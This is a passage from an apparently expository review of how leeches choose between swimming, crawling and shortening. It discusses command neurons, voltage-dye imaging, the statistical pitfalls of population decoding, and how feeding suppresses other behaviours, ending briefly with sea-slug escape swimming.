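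Lamb and Calabrese infer that the trigger cells are multifunctional while cell 204 is dedicated to swimming. Separate experiments support the first inference by showing that Tr1 can also start crawling. The inference about cell 204 is weaker. The cell is inhibited during shortening, which shows that the leech does not use it to shorten, but it could still take part in other movements.

### One pair of cells, two ways of moving

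Swimming and crawling are harder to tell apart than swimming and shortening, because a touch at the rear can lead to either swimming or crawling. The activity of neurons that respond to the touch won't differ between these two outcomes unless something else also influences those neurons.

The leech's head brain contains a pair of neurons called R3b-1, after the cluster they lie in. Their fibres run down the whole nerve cord and branch in every ganglion. Esch, Mesce and Kristan (2002) reported in *Evidence for sequential decision making in the medicinal leech* that stimulating one of these cells reliably makes the leech move, but that the kind of movement depends on the water around it.

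The researchers worked with partly dissected leeches, leaving enough of the body intact to feel the water and move in it. Stimulating R3b-1 produced crawling when the water was low, swimming when it was high, and a mixture of the two at intermediate levels. Esch and Kristan, in *How the leech decides to swim or crawl*, reported that water depth had a similar effect on fully intact leeches. Stimulating one neuron therefore reproduced the same range of behaviour, including the hybrids. This is important because dissection and current injection could easily have produced an odd result that never occurs in a healthy animal.

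Esch, Mesce and Kristan concluded that the leech decides in stages. R3b-1 contributes to a decision to move, and a further process uses information about the surroundings to determine whether the animal swims or crawls. On this account, R3b-1 would be a command-like neuron for locomotion in general. Asking whether R3b-1 "chooses swimming" would be misleading, because its activity alone does not specify swimming.

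The experiment gives good evidence that different cells contribute to the two parts of the decision, but weaker evidence that one part comes before the other. The leech was already in shallow or deep water when the experimenters switched on the current, so signals from its skin could have prepared the cord for crawling or swimming before R3b-1 fired. Stimulating R3b-1 would then have triggered a movement that the rest of the nervous system was already biased towards.

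Factors other than water can also determine the outcome. In isolated nerve cords, which have no skin to sense the water, stimulating R3b-1 still normally produced either the swimming pattern or the crawling pattern. Something inside the cord must have determined which pattern occurred. The effect of the stimulation depended on the state of many cells that the experimenters had not manipulated.

### A strict command neuron for crawling

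Ten years later, Puhl, Masino and Mesce made a much stronger claim about the same neuron in *Necessary, sufficient and permissive* (2012). They reported that a single R3b-1 neuron was necessary and sufficient for fictive crawling, and called it a command neuron "in the strictest sense". Activity in R3b-1 also changed the length of each crawling cycle.

Without added dopamine, stimulating R3b-1 could produce swimming or crawling. When the researchers exposed the nervous system to dopamine, stimulating the neuron produced no locomotion other than crawling. Dopamine also made R3b-1 fire in bursts at the pace of crawling, even after the researchers had removed signals that might have reached it from the crawling circuits in the cord.

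This is compatible with the crawling rhythm that Radice and colleagues recorded from single ganglia, which were cut off from the head brain and therefore from R3b-1. Each ganglion has its own pattern generator, but the leech moves forward only if these generators fire one after another from front to back. R3b-1 appears to be necessary for this coordination.

*Functional Recovery of a Locomotor Network after Injury* (Puhl, Bigelow and colleagues, 2018) reports control experiments on nerve cords from uninjured leeches. In ten complete cords bathed in dopamine, 92 per cent of bursts had the front-to-back timing of a crawl. In chains of five ganglia from three leeches, without the head brain, every recorded ganglion still produced bursts, but only 2 or 3 per cent of these had the right timing relative to the next recorded ganglion.

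Other experiments have found that chains of three ganglia can fire in front-to-back order without the brain, though with much longer delays between segments. Some of the coordination must therefore come from the ganglia. The head brain adds the timing needed for an effective crawl. It is reasonable to count this timing as part of the behaviour, since a leech whose segments contracted in no particular order would not get anywhere. But R3b-1 is then "necessary for crawling" only in the sense that the coordinated movement requires it under the conditions tested, because each ganglion can produce its rhythm without it.

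R3b-1 also shows that the strict definition is of little use for understanding selection. The cell meets the definition for crawling, but it can also produce swimming, depending on water depth and dopamine, neither of which is part of the definition. The relay cell in the imaginary circuit discussed earlier passed both tests because it came after the decision, whereas R3b-1 passes them for crawling even though the same activity could have led to a different movement.

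In these experiments, the dopamine was in the fluid around the nervous system, so it could reach many cells at once. In an intact leech, neurons might release it in particular places and for shorter periods. The experiments show that dopamine can make crawling the outcome, but not where it acts in an intact leech or which neurons normally use it to produce crawling.

### Putting the head brain back

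Most of the classic experiments on the swimming circuit used nerve cords without a head brain because these cords respond more predictably. In a cord that runs from the third ganglion to the tail brain, an electric shock to a nerve reliably starts swimming once it exceeds a certain voltage. With the head brain attached, no voltage works every time, and the cord occasionally swims without a shock.

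Removing the head brain makes the circuit much easier to study, but it also removes much of the variability that a theory of decision-making has to explain. Mullins and Friesen therefore asked whether neurons have the same effects when the head brain is present.

They concentrated on E21, a neuron in the last of the 21 ganglia. Its fibre runs the length of the cord, and a touch anywhere along the body can excite it. E21 directly excites cell 205 and all seven of the cells numbered 204. In more than 50 cords without a head brain, they had seen E21 enhance swimming. By the usual standards, it looked like a simple swim-promoting cell.

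In the new experiments, the researchers started each bout of swimming by shocking a nerve. On some trials they injected current into E21 partway through the bout, making it fire between 20 and 55 times a second, and compared these bouts with ones in which they left E21 alone. They measured the length of each bout by counting the bursts of the motor neuron DE-3, which bursts once per swimming cycle.

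Without the head brain, stimulating E21 roughly doubled the average length of a bout, from 25.8 bursts to 54.7, and bouts became longer in all seven cords. With the head brain attached, the averages were almost identical, at 18.1 bursts without stimulation and 17.5 with it, but E21 still affected swimming in some cords. Stimulation significantly lengthened swimming in three of the eleven cords, shortened it in two and had no clear effect in the other six. In some cords, swimming stopped soon after the current began, which never happened without the head brain.

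The effect on speed was also mixed. E21 made swimming faster in all seven cords without a head brain. With the head brain attached, it made swimming slower in five of nine cords and faster in only two.

Cell 204 was also less reliable with the head brain attached. Without the head brain, stimulating the cell lengthened swimming in all nine cords. With it attached, stimulation significantly lengthened swimming in one cord of nine and shortened it in another. Most of the remaining differences were not statistically significant, so the main finding is that a normally strong effect became weak or inconsistent. The evidence that cell 204 can actively suppress swimming comes from very few animals.

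Mullins and Friesen also added serotonin, which makes leeches more likely to swim, to the fluid around the isolated cords that still had a head brain, but did not need it for the cords without one. Serotonin could have contributed to the mixed results, but it probably doesn't fully explain them, because they also used it in experiments on partly intact leeches, where E21 had a consistent effect.

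To examine the connection between the two neurons, the researchers recorded from E21 and a cell 204 at the same time in five cords with the head brain attached, then removed the head brain from four of them and repeated the test. Each additional spike per second in E21 went with 0.32 more spikes per second in cell 204 when the head brain was attached, and about 0.65 more without it. E21's firing rate also accounted for less of the variation in cell 204's response with the head brain attached (56 per cent) than without it (80 per cent).

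A weaker connection could explain why E21 sometimes fails to promote swimming, but not how stimulating E21 can cut a bout short, since even the weakened connection excites cell 204. Mullins and Friesen propose that E21 and cell 204 also excite neurons in the head brain that suppress swimming. Whether stimulation promotes or suppresses swimming could then depend on the state of the brain. Nobody has identified these neurons, but the hypothesis is plausible because the head brain is known to inhibit swimming.

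When the researchers removed only the upper part of the head brain, cell 204 had purely excitatory effects on swimming speed in the three cords tested, while E21 still shortened bouts in two cords out of four. The upper part therefore seems responsible for most of the variation in cell 204's effects, while both the upper and lower parts seem responsible for the variation in E21's. The samples are small, and the researchers could test cell 204's effect on bout length in only one such cord.

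### Giving the leech something to respond to

An isolated nerve cord includes the brain but receives no sensory input from the surroundings. Mullins and Friesen tested whether this explained the inconsistent results by keeping the front half of the leech largely intact and hanging it in a well of deep saline. They exposed the rear half of the nerve cord so that they could still reach E21 with an electrode.

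Most of the inconsistency disappeared. Stimulating E21 lengthened swimming in every animal tested, whether or not the head brain was attached. It also made swimming significantly faster in ten of the twelve animals with a head brain; of the other two, one was a clear exception and one fell just short of significance. Oddly, the preparation most like a living leech gave nearly the same results as the one least like it, the isolated cord without a head brain.

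The researchers suspended the leech in deep, still water because those surroundings favour swimming, and a leech there has little reason to do anything else. They expect E21's effects to vary again in a natural setting, where conditions change from moment to moment, so the results in deep water don't show that the simplified cord gave the right answer.

Another of their experiments supports this view. They filled the well with small pebbles, giving the leech something to crawl on, and varied the depth of the saline. In low fluid, stimulating E21 produced crawling in all four animals with a head brain. In fluid that just covered the leech, it could produce crawling interrupted by short bouts of swimming. With about a centimetre of fluid above the animal, it produced swimming and never crawling. In low fluid, it also occasionally produced shortening. One leech stayed contracted for the 41 seconds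 of stimulation and another 90 seconds afterwards.

E21 can start three behaviours that the leech normally keeps separate. This makes sense if its activity mainly indicates that something has touched the body. In deep water, swimming away may be the best response, while in a shallow puddle the leech can crawl or pull back. The rest of the nervous system has to combine E21's signal with others to produce a particular behaviour.

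In deeper fluid, stimulating E21 made the three animals without a head brain swim. In low fluid they often did nothing, and only long, intense stimulation sometimes produced one or two swimming movements in the air. They could not crawl properly, because coordinated crawling normally requires the head brain, but they were physically able to make swimming movements and mostly did not. The cord itself must therefore use some information about the surroundings, so the head brain is not the only place where the response to E21 can change.

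Together with the shortening experiments, this makes it difficult to locate the choice at either end of the swimming circuit. Cells near the top are active in several behaviours. Cells nearer the pattern generator, such as cell 204, are more closely linked to swimming, but signals from the head brain and the skin change the effect of their activity.

### Crawling after the cord is cut

Silencing experiments have a similar weakness, because what an animal can do without a neuron may change with time. For example, cutting a leech's nerve cord just behind the head brain severs the fibres of R3b-1 and every other neuron that sends signals from the head to the body. The leech immediately loses the ability to crawl, but regains it a few weeks later.

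Puhl and colleagues made this cut between the second and third ganglia and filmed the leeches every two or three days. In a group of ten, none crawled during the first three days and only one was crawling by the sixth. By the fifteenth day more than 70 per cent had recovered, and the rest did so later. Across 20 leeches, full recovery took an average of 19 days. Leeches that had the same operation without the cut crawled normally throughout.

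The cut fibres had not grown back together. In earlier experiments, leeches had recovered despite steps to prevent such regrowth. Those experiments also suggested that the ganglion just behind the cut was important for recovery, because removing it from a recovered leech abolished crawling again and the animal had to recover a second time.

To test whether the leeches had recovered because their ganglia had learned to coordinate themselves, the researchers removed the nerve cords of 15 recovered animals and bathed the cords in dopamine. Each ganglion could produce bursts at a normal crawling pace, but the bursts rarely occurred in the right order, even though the same animals had crawled normally before the dissection. Only 18 per cent of bursts had the correct timing across all three recording sites, and coordination almost never lasted for three consecutive cycles.

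The nerve connection to the body helped leeches recover the ability to crawl. In another group of 11 leeches, the researchers cut the cord and also the nerves connecting the first ganglion behind the cut to its own segment of the body. About 40 per cent of these leeches were crawling after 24 to 32 days, by which time all ten leeches with only the cord cut had recovered. Even after 50 days, only about 55 per cent of the leeches with both cuts could crawl. Cutting the same nerves in eight leeches with intact cords had no noticeable effect on crawling.

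The researchers then traced the nerves they had cut. The leeches that had recovered were those whose nerve fibres had grown back into the body wall. Signals from the moving body had apparently taken over the timing that the head brain used to provide, although uninjured leeches did not need those signals in that segment.

This recovery shows that the result of a removal experiment can depend on when the experimenter tests the animal. In the Mauthner cell experiments, researchers who tested too early could mistake the effects of a surviving axon for those of other neurons. In the leech, someone who waited too long, such as a month after cutting the cord, might conclude that crawling had never needed signals from the head. The recovery does not refute the finding that R3b-1 is necessary in an uninjured leech, because the recovered animals had a reorganised nervous system and the cut had removed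 many other descending neurons besides R3b-1.

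## Recording many leech neurons while the animal chooses between swimming and crawling

Stimulating or silencing a neuron shows what that neuron can do, but the experimenter has to pick the neuron in advance. Recording many cells at once removes the need to pick one. The same stimulus must be able to lead to either behaviour, because otherwise a cell whose activity differed before swimming and before crawling might only be responding to a difference in the stimulus.

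In *Optical Imaging of Neuronal Populations During Decision-Making* (2005), Briggman, Abarbanel and Kristan gave isolated leech nerve cords identical shocks to a nerve. The cords produced fictive swimming about half the time and fictive crawling about half the time.

An even split also makes small influences easier to see. Suppose an extra input multiplies the odds of swimming by 2.7. If swimming and crawling were equally likely, the input raises the chance of swimming from 50 to 73 per cent. If the leech already swam 95 per cent of the time, the same input raises the chance only to 98 per cent, and an experimenter would need hundreds of trials to notice.

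### Watching voltage with a dye

To record from many cells at once, the researchers stained one ganglion with a voltage-sensitive dye and filmed it. The dye had two parts. One stayed on the outer face of the cell membrane, and the other, which was electrically charged, moved across the membrane when the voltage changed. The dye's brightness depended on the distance between them, so changes in a cell's brightness followed changes in its voltage.

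The researchers filmed the ventral (belly) side of the ganglion and could follow 130 to 150 cells in each of six preparations. That is roughly a third of the ganglion and less than two per cent of the neurons in the cord, but far more than anyone could reach with electrodes. The dye showed small shifts in voltage as well as spikes.

The drawback was that the charged part of the dye takes time to cross the membrane, so the light lags behind the voltage. Tomina and Wagenaar put the response times of dyes of this type anywhere from milliseconds to seconds. The lag matters in an experiment about which signal comes first. The researchers recorded the motor nerves with electrodes, which have no such lag, so if a dye signal came before the motor nerve signal, the true lead was probably longer than the measured one. Comparisons between stained cells are safer because the lag affects them all, though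 not necessarily by the same amount.

### The cells that differed first

For each cell, Briggman and colleagues calculated a discrimination time, the earliest moment at which its activity differed reliably between trials that ended in swimming and trials that ended in crawling. They did the same for the motor nerves to find when the two behaviours became distinguishable.

In each preparation, the activity of about 17 to 19 cells differed between swimming and crawling before the activity of the motor nerves did. The two behaviours can therefore be distinguished inside the ganglion before the movement begins.

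These cells did not necessarily make the choice. The same early difference would appear in the recording if a cell influenced the outcome, received an early copy of a signal from cells that did, or prepared the muscles for a movement that other cells had determined.

A discrimination time also depends on how noisy the recording is. If two cells' activity in swim and crawl trials starts to diverge at the same moment, but slowly, the difference will be detectable sooner in the cell with the cleaner recording. Averaging over more trials would also make the measured time earlier. The cell with the earliest discrimination time may therefore just have the clearest signal.

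### Combining the cells

The researchers then asked whether the cells' combined activity distinguished swimming from crawling earlier than any single cell's activity did. They used standard methods, principal component analysis and a linear discriminant.

At any moment, a recording of 140 cells is a list of 140 numbers, x₁ to x₁₄₀. It can be treated as a point in a space with 140 dimensions, and as the cells' voltages change, the point traces a path. Many cells rise and fall together, so the path mostly stays within a few directions. Principal component analysis finds these directions. It starts from the covariance matrix C, a table of how strongly each pair of cells varies together, and solves

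C v = λ v

Each solution v is a direction, made up of one number per cell, and its λ is the amount of variance along that direction. The direction with the largest λ is the first principal component, the next largest is the second, and so on. The position of the ganglion's activity along component k is

yₖ = vₖ₁(x₁ − x̄₁) + vₖ₂(x₂ − x̄₂) + … + vₖₙ(xₙ − x̄ₙ)

where n is the number of cells and x̄ is each cell's average. Keeping only the leading components replaces 140 numbers with a handful.

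Principal component analysis takes no account of which trials ended in swimming. The linear discriminant does. It looks for the weighted sum

d = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₖyₖ

that best separates the two kinds of trial, meaning that the averages of d for swimming and crawling are as far apart as possible compared with the spread of d within each behaviour. The best weights are

w = S⁻¹(m_swim − m_crawl)

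where the m terms are the average positions on swim and crawl trials, and S is the covariance matrix within each behaviour. If the components did not vary together at all, each weight would just be the difference in averages divided by the variance. S⁻¹ also corrects for noise that the components share, which turns out to be important.

Finally, the weights on the components can be converted back into weights on the cells. Cell i's weight is the sum w₁v₁ᵢ + w₂v₂ᵢ + … over all the components kept. A cell with a large weight, positive or negative, contributes a lot to the combined signal.

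The combined signal separated swimming from crawling about 290 milliseconds before the earliest single cell did. Plotted over time, the ganglion's activity followed similar paths after every shock, then branched towards swimming or crawling. In two of the 60 trials, it first headed towards the pattern typical of one behaviour and then turned towards the other.

Those two trials fit Kristan's picture of a ball rolling over a landscape with hollows, where the ball can start towards one hollow and end up in another. They also suggest that a discrimination time shouldn't be read as the moment of commitment. But two trials are few, and noise in the recording could look like a change of course.

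### How much the 290 milliseconds can show

Pooling cells gives an earlier signal even when the decision is not spread across the population, so the earlier population signal does not prove that the decision was distributed before any single cell reflected it.

Suppose that the activity of 25 cells starts to differ between swim and crawl trials at the same instant. In each cell, the difference grows by one unit per second, and the noise is independent with a standard deviation of one unit. If a researcher can detect the difference once it equals one standard deviation of the noise, detection takes one second with a single cell. Averaging the 25 cells leaves the difference unchanged but divides the noise by five, so detection takes 0.2 seconds. The difference is therefore detectable 800 milliseconds earlier in the population average than in a single cell, although no cell began to differ before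 any other. The 25 cells could all be following one cell that was not recorded.

Information about the coming behaviour was therefore present across many cells while it was still too weak to detect in one. A researcher who looked only at single cells would have dated the split too late. The result does not show whether the many cells were producing the choice or receiving it.

The researchers tuned the settings of their analysis to find the earliest time at which the population's activity distinguished swimming from crawling. This is a reasonable way to look for a faint early signal, but it makes the comparison with single cells less fair, because the earliest result from many attempts will tend to be early partly by chance.

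With so few trials, an analysis could separate the two behaviours by chance. Sixty trials over six preparations is an average of ten each, or about five of each behaviour. In a space of nine or more dimensions, a flat boundary can always divide ten points perfectly, however they are labelled, so a linear discriminant applied directly to 140 cells would "predict" the choice perfectly from pure noise. Reducing the data to a few components helps, but doesn't remove the problem. With three components, a flat boundary can still perfectly separate about a quarter of the possible labellings of ten points (260 of 1,024).

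The usual way to guard against overfitting is to fit the weights on some trials and test them on others. In their local bending experiment, Tomina and Wagenaar left out one trial at a time and used the rest to predict which of two sensory cells they had stimulated. Predictions from activity before the stimulus were right 50.9 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. A population discrimination time is convincing to the extent that it passes this kind of check, with the settings fixed before anyone looks at the trials left out.

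### A large weight on a cell that knows nothing

Even when the combined signal predicts the choice, the cells with the largest weights are not necessarily the ones to investigate. Haufe and colleagues explained why in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2014), and an example with two imaginary cells shows the problem.

Cell A carries a choice signal, which is +1 on swim trials and −1 on crawl trials. It also carries noise that it shares with cell B, with a standard deviation of 5, and private noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. Cell B carries the same shared noise and its own private noise, also with a standard deviation of 0.5, but no choice signal.

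On one swim trial, the shared noise is −6, cell A reads −4.7 and cell B reads −6.2. Cell A alone suggests a crawl trial, but subtracting B from A removes the shared noise and leaves +1.5, which correctly indicates swimming.

The table below shows the separation between the two choices over many trials, in standard deviations of the noise. The last column gives the share of trials that a simple cut-off would classify correctly.

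| Signal used | Separation | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| B alone | 0 | 50% |
| A alone | 0.4 | 58% |
| First principal component of A and B | 0.2 | 54% |
| A minus B | 2.8 | 92% |

Fitting the linear discriminant produces the subtraction, with weights of about 4.02 for cell A and −3.98 for cell B. Someone who ranked the cells by the size of their weights would conclude that B was nearly as important to the choice as A, even though B's average activity is the same whether the animal swims or crawls.

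The table also shows a risk in the earlier step. The first principal component holds about 99 per cent of the variance in these two cells, but nearly all of it is shared noise. Keeping only that component would discard most of the information about the choice.

Shared noise of this sort is common in dye recordings. According to Tomina and Wagenaar, a movement of less than one per cent of a cell's diameter can change its measured brightness by well over one per cent, far more than the real voltage signals do. They removed the cooling fans from their cameras because the vibration spoiled the images, and they corrected for the remaining motion with software. If the software misses some of that motion, the analysis could give a cell a large weight because its signal helps cancel the resulting noise.

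Haufe and colleagues also showed how to correct this by multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix. This gives a pattern that shows how much each cell's activity changes with the choice. In the example, the values are correctly 2 for cell A and 0 for cell B. But the pattern cannot show whether cell A influences the choice or only reflects it. Testing that requires changing the cell's activity and seeing what the leech does.

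### The test of cell 208

Briggman and colleagues put an electrode into one cell at a time, passed current to depolarise or hyperpolarise it while they shocked the nerve, and counted how often the cord produced the motor pattern for swimming and how often it produced the one for crawling.

They first tested the obvious candidates, cells whose activity differed early between swim and crawl trials. None of the 33 they tested biased the choice. They then tested 17 cells with large weights in the linear discriminant, and one of these, cell 208, did bias it. Hyperpolarising cell 208 during the shock made swimming more likely, while depolarising it made crawling more likely or delayed the start of swimming.

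Depolarising cell 208 made swimming less likely, which is unexpected because the cell belongs to the pattern generator for swimming. In the usual diagram of the circuit, it sits two levels below the trigger cells, and cell 204 excites it when starting a bout of swimming.

Older experiments make the direction of this effect less surprising. Pressure and painful stimuli to the skin, which can make a leech swim, inhibit cell 208 through intermediate neurons. Experimenters had also occasionally set off a full bout of swimming by evoking brief waves of hyperpolarisation in the cell. During swimming, the cell's voltage rises and falls in every cycle, so hyperpolarising it at the right moment might help to start the rhythm, although nobody has shown that this is how it biases the choice.

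Finding one such cell in 50 tests calls for some caution. If each test had a one-in-twenty chance of a false positive, two or three of the 50 cells should have appeared to bias the choice by luck. The result for cell 208 is more convincing than a lucky positive because opposite currents had opposite effects, and chance would have to produce both. Other laboratories can also find cell 208 again, which is not true of many of the cells in a dye recording.

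The failures are harder to interpret. Suppose an experimenter gave ten shocks while depolarising a cell and ten while hyperpolarising it. If swimming followed two of the first ten shocks and eight of the second ten, the difference would be statistically significant (p ≈ 0.02, Fisher's exact test). With three and seven, it would not be (p ≈ 0.18). So a cell could more than double the frequency of swimming and still be recorded as having no effect. The 33 failures are good evidence that discriminating early doesn't make a cell powerful, but those cells may still contribute to the choice, especially if it depends on many small contributions that an experimenter can only change one at a time.

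The success also does not make cell 208 a command neuron. The researchers combined the current with a shock that could already produce either behaviour, so they did not test whether cell 208 was sufficient to start one. Both behaviours still occurred, so cell 208 was not necessary for either. It changed the outcome when many other cells had made the two behaviours almost equally likely, as one cell could in the imaginary group of five described earlier.

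It is still remarkable that injecting current into one cell 208, in one ganglion, could change what the whole cord did. The other ganglia have their own copies of the cell, and the experimenters did not inject current into those. Either the cord was very finely balanced between swimming and crawling, or one ganglion can strongly influence the others.

### Had the choice already been made?

In his 2008 review, Kristan took the imaging results as a sign that command neurons carry out a choice that a larger population has already made. The 2005 paper more cautiously described its findings as a "middle ground" between a decision by single cells and one by the whole population.

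Other evidence from the leech gives some support to the stronger reading. Cell 204 can trigger swimming even in a feeding leech, so at least one command-like neuron can act downstream of where a behavior is selected. If the population's activity distinguishes swimming from crawling before any single cell's activity does, it seems natural to infer that the single cells receive the result of the decision.

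But the imaging experiment compared the population only with other cells on the ventral side of one ganglion, not with the command neurons. Trigger cells such as Tr1 and R3b-1 have their cell bodies in the head brain, outside the imaged area. If one of them had fired differently on swim and crawl trials before anything changed in the ganglion, its effects would have appeared in the recording as an early population signal. To establish which activity diverged first, researchers would have to record the command neurons and the population simultaneously.

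Cell 208 also fits poorly with the stronger reading, in which the population determines the choice, and command neurons then activate the pattern generator that produces the movement. On that reading, a cell in the pattern generator should not influence the choice, but cell 208 does. The pattern generators for swimming and crawling may compete directly, or cell 208 may send signals back to cells higher in the circuit. In either case, the steps are not as separate as the sequence implies.

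The "middle ground" fits the evidence better. Most cells that predicted the choice could not change it when tested alone, but one, cell 208, could. This counts against both the theory that each of these cells can determine the choice and the theory that no individual cell matters. Esch and Kristan had already suggested a hierarchy in which each successive level of neurons chooses among a narrower range of behaviours and uses more sensory information. In such a hierarchy, cell 208 might take part in a late step, when the leech is going to move but has not yet settled on swimming or crawling. The experiment can't confirm this, because the shocks may have already ruled out other behaviours.

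It also left out what happened before the shock. The same stimulus can lead to different behaviours because of chance events after it arrives, or because the nervous system was already in a different state, in which case the choice was partly settled before the trial began. Briggman and colleagues did not study the resting state, and dye recordings are poorly suited to it. The dye fades under bright light, so researchers subtract slow changes in brightness, which could also remove a small, steady difference in a cell's voltage. The recordings could therefore miss a cell that starts every swim trial two millivolts higher than every crawl trial, even though it might be the most informative cell in the ganglion.

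### Which cells swimming and crawling share

Briggman and Kristan examined whether swimming and crawling use separate cells, which would make it reasonable to look for two rival groups, in *Imaging dedicated and multifunctional neural circuits generating distinct behaviors* (2006). They again used the slow dye and imaged one side of the ganglion at a time. For each cell, they measured coherence with the rhythm, a number from 0 to 1 for how consistently the cell's voltage rises and falls in step with the movement. They found some cells dedicated to one behaviour, but most cells that followed the swimming rhythm also followed the crawling rhythm.

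The size of the overlap depends heavily on the method. Briggman and Kristan counted 188 cells involved in crawling, while Tomina and Wagenaar later counted only 56, in the same species and with a better dye. Tomina and Wagenaar filmed each crawl for 50 seconds instead of 60. They also had to remove the protective sheath from both faces of the ganglion, and after this the cord typically crawled for only three or four cycles at a time. With so few cycles it is hard to show that a cell is following the rhythm, so many cells that take part in crawling probably fell below the cut-off.

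The older study also missed cells, but for a different reason. Its dye was slow and its camera took only ten pictures a second during swimming, which blurs an oscillation that repeats once or twice a second. Its maps left out some motor neurons that clearly oscillate during swimming, such as the AE cells. Tomina and Wagenaar used a dye that follows voltage almost instantly, and they filmed swimming at 50 pictures a second.

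The earlier count of 188 for crawling is therefore probably closer to the truth, and the later study's estimate that 43 per cent of cells take part in at least two of three behaviours is probably too low. Both studies found that the circuits share many cells, so competition between two entirely separate groups is unlikely. Smaller groups of dedicated cells could still compete, with shared cells downstream.

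### Early activity that all behaviours have in common

Frady, Kapoor and colleagues (2016), in *Scalable Semisupervised Functional Neurocartography Reveals Canonical Neurons in Behavioral Networks*, found another reason not to confuse early activity with the choice. They imaged ganglion 10 in eight leeches during fictive shortening, swimming and local bending. They triggered shortening by shocking a nerve near the front of the cord and swimming by shocking one further back, both with short pulses at 20 per second for a quarter of a second.

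One group of 17 neurons depolarised rapidly at the start of all three behaviours, before the motor pattern of any of them was recognisable. The researchers called this group a preparatory network. It partly overlaps with a group of 39 neurons that were consistently active in swimming. The preparatory network appears to depend on the S cell, the fast-conducting neuron that is not needed to carry the shortening signal along the body. The researchers stimulated the S cell directly and found that it connects to several neurons in the network.

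These 17 neurons are among the earliest to respond, but they respond the same way before shortening, swimming and bending, so their response can't specify which one is coming. It might make the leech readier to move in general. Because a neuron can respond early without distinguishing between behaviors, Briggman and colleagues measured when cells' activity differed between outcomes, rather than when the cells became active. Frady and colleagues didn't image crawling, so it is not known whether the same neurons also respond before a crawl.

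Their main purpose was to make it easier to find the same cell in different leeches. Researchers had previously identified only about a third of the neurons in a ganglion, and many look alike. N cells and T cells, for instance, are similar in size and position.

Frady and colleagues therefore described each neuron by its position and by how it responded in the three behaviours. A single feature can rarely pick out one neuron among hundreds, but a combination can. Eight yes-or-no features could in principle distinguish 256 neurons. Software proposed matches between animals, and a person accepted or rejected them. Each behaviour added useful information, while cell size added almost none. When the researchers added two columns of random numbers to the description, they could no longer tell apart nearly half of the neurons they had distinguished before. This is another example of how easily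 irrelevant measurements distort an analysis of many cells.

The method let researchers find particular neurons during an experiment and put electrodes into them. This would let them test far more high-weight cells than the original 17 and repeat each test in several animals.

### Seeing both sides of the ganglion

The 2005 swim-or-crawl recordings covered only the ventral side. Tomina and Wagenaar imaged both sides, and their results give some idea of what the 2005 recordings could have missed. In one experiment they stimulated either the left or the right P cell, ten times each, and looked for neurons whose activity indicated which side they had stimulated. In the first half-second, an average of 35 cells on the ventral face indicated the side with at least 75 per cent accuracy, compared with 52 on the dorsal face.

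This comparison is limited because the stimulus differed from trial to trial, so the cells were distinguishing two touches rather than two choices. But it shows how quickly a difference spreads: within half a second, it appeared in the activity of close to 90 cells in one ganglion, including many that no one had linked to local bending. If a choice between swimming and crawling spreads as fast, most of the cells that predict it will only be receiving the result from other cells, not helping to make the choice.

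Tomina and Wagenaar also grouped cells whose activity rose and fell together. During local bending, most groups lay almost entirely on one face of the ganglion, and crawling showed a similar but less extreme pattern. During swimming, the groups commonly included cells from both faces, so a camera recording only the ventral side would have missed parts of them.

None of these later studies repeated the swim-or-crawl test. Tomina and Wagenaar, like Frady and colleagues, used a different stimulus for each behaviour, so the position of the electrode largely determined what the leech did. Their maps show which cells take part in each movement, but neither study included trials in which the leech could have either swum or crawled, so they can't confirm or refute the finding about cell 208.

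Repeating the test with both sides of the ganglion in view would be difficult. The surgery that exposes both sides also makes crawling short and irregular, and an experiment on choice needs swimming and crawling to occur often. If the cord had nearly stopped crawling, the numbers of swims and crawls would be very uneven, and cell 208's influence would be hard to see.

Ashaber and colleagues used the same double-sided method and the same separate stimuli, but recorded swimming, crawling and local bending from a single ganglion of one leech. One animal is too few to show how often a cell takes part in a behaviour. But because all the activity comes from the same set of neurons, researchers can compare it with the connections between those particular cells.

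## Tracing the connections between behaviours in leeches, sea slugs and fruit flies

When an animal performs one behaviour instead of another, the signals for the other must stop somewhere between the senses and the muscles. Researchers who know how the cells connect can look for that place. When a leech shortens instead of swimming, for example, touch excites the trigger cells for swimming, but inhibition stops the signal at cell 204. In other conflicts between behaviours, the signal stops at other points, sometimes in the same animal.

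### A touch during a meal

A medicinal leech may go a year or more between meals, and a full meal increases its weight by more than 800 per cent. Gaudry and Kristan describe a comparison of six leech species, three that feed on blood and three carnivores. Before feeding, all six responded to touch in much the same way. During a meal the carnivores still shortened, swam and crawled, but the blood feeders mostly made small local movements or did nothing. Blood feeding probably evolved more than once among these species, so diet explains the difference better than ancestry does.

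In the medicinal leech, the signal from the P cells weakens during a meal, either because they release less of their signalling chemical or because the cells that receive it become less sensitive. In experiments published in 2009, Gaudry and Kristan made a P cell fire twice, half a second apart, and compared the two responses in the next cell. If the receiving cell had become less sensitive, both responses should shrink by the same proportion. If the P cell released less the first time, it would have more left for the second, so the second response should shrink less. The second response shrank less, so the change is in the P cell's own terminals.

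Serotonin probably causes this change. Adding it to the fluid around the nervous system had the same effects as feeding. Mianserin, a drug that blocks serotonin's action, reversed these effects, even in leeches that were eating. Nobody has found the cells that release this serotonin. When Gaudry stimulated the Retzius cells, the largest serotonin neurons in the leech, the P cells' signal did not weaken.

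Feeding in leeches blocks touch signals before they split into pathways for different behaviours, so it suppresses shortening, swimming and crawling together. It also suppresses local bending, which would not seem to interfere with feeding. This is easier to explain if feeding blocks touch in general than if command neurons for feeding compete with those for each behaviour that would interrupt a meal.

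Gaudry and Kristan argue that the P cell terminals are the only place where taking in blood suppresses other behaviours. The evidence is good for swimming, because cell 204 could still make a feeding leech swim, and blood serum on the lip did not change the voltage of the trigger cell Tr1. These results do not exclude a second block on shortening or crawling, because neither experiment followed those pathways to the muscles.

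The meal also suppresses swimming by stretching the body. When the researchers cut the connection to the head brain and injected saline into the gut, swimming decreased within seconds, and the effect was reversible. Some bouts still started, which suggests that stretching makes swimming harder to sustain, probably by acting on cell 204 or the pattern generator. This would help explain why a leech that has finished feeding and responds to touch again still tends to crawl instead of swim.

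Leeches can resolve a conflict between tastes even earlier. When experimenters mixed an unpleasant chemical into a food solution, the nerves from the leech's lip became less active. The taste receptors may therefore combine the signals for and against feeding before either reaches the central nervous system.

### Swimming and feeding in a sea slug

In the predatory sea slug *Pleurobranchaea*, the circuit that produces swimming to escape painful stimuli also blocks feeding. In *Neuronal elements that mediate escape swimming* (1995), Jing and Gillette studied A1, a pair of neurons in the swimming pattern generator. Painful touches and chemicals excited A1, but food did not. When A1 fired in slugs induced to feed, the slugs stopped feeding and pulled in their feeding tubes.

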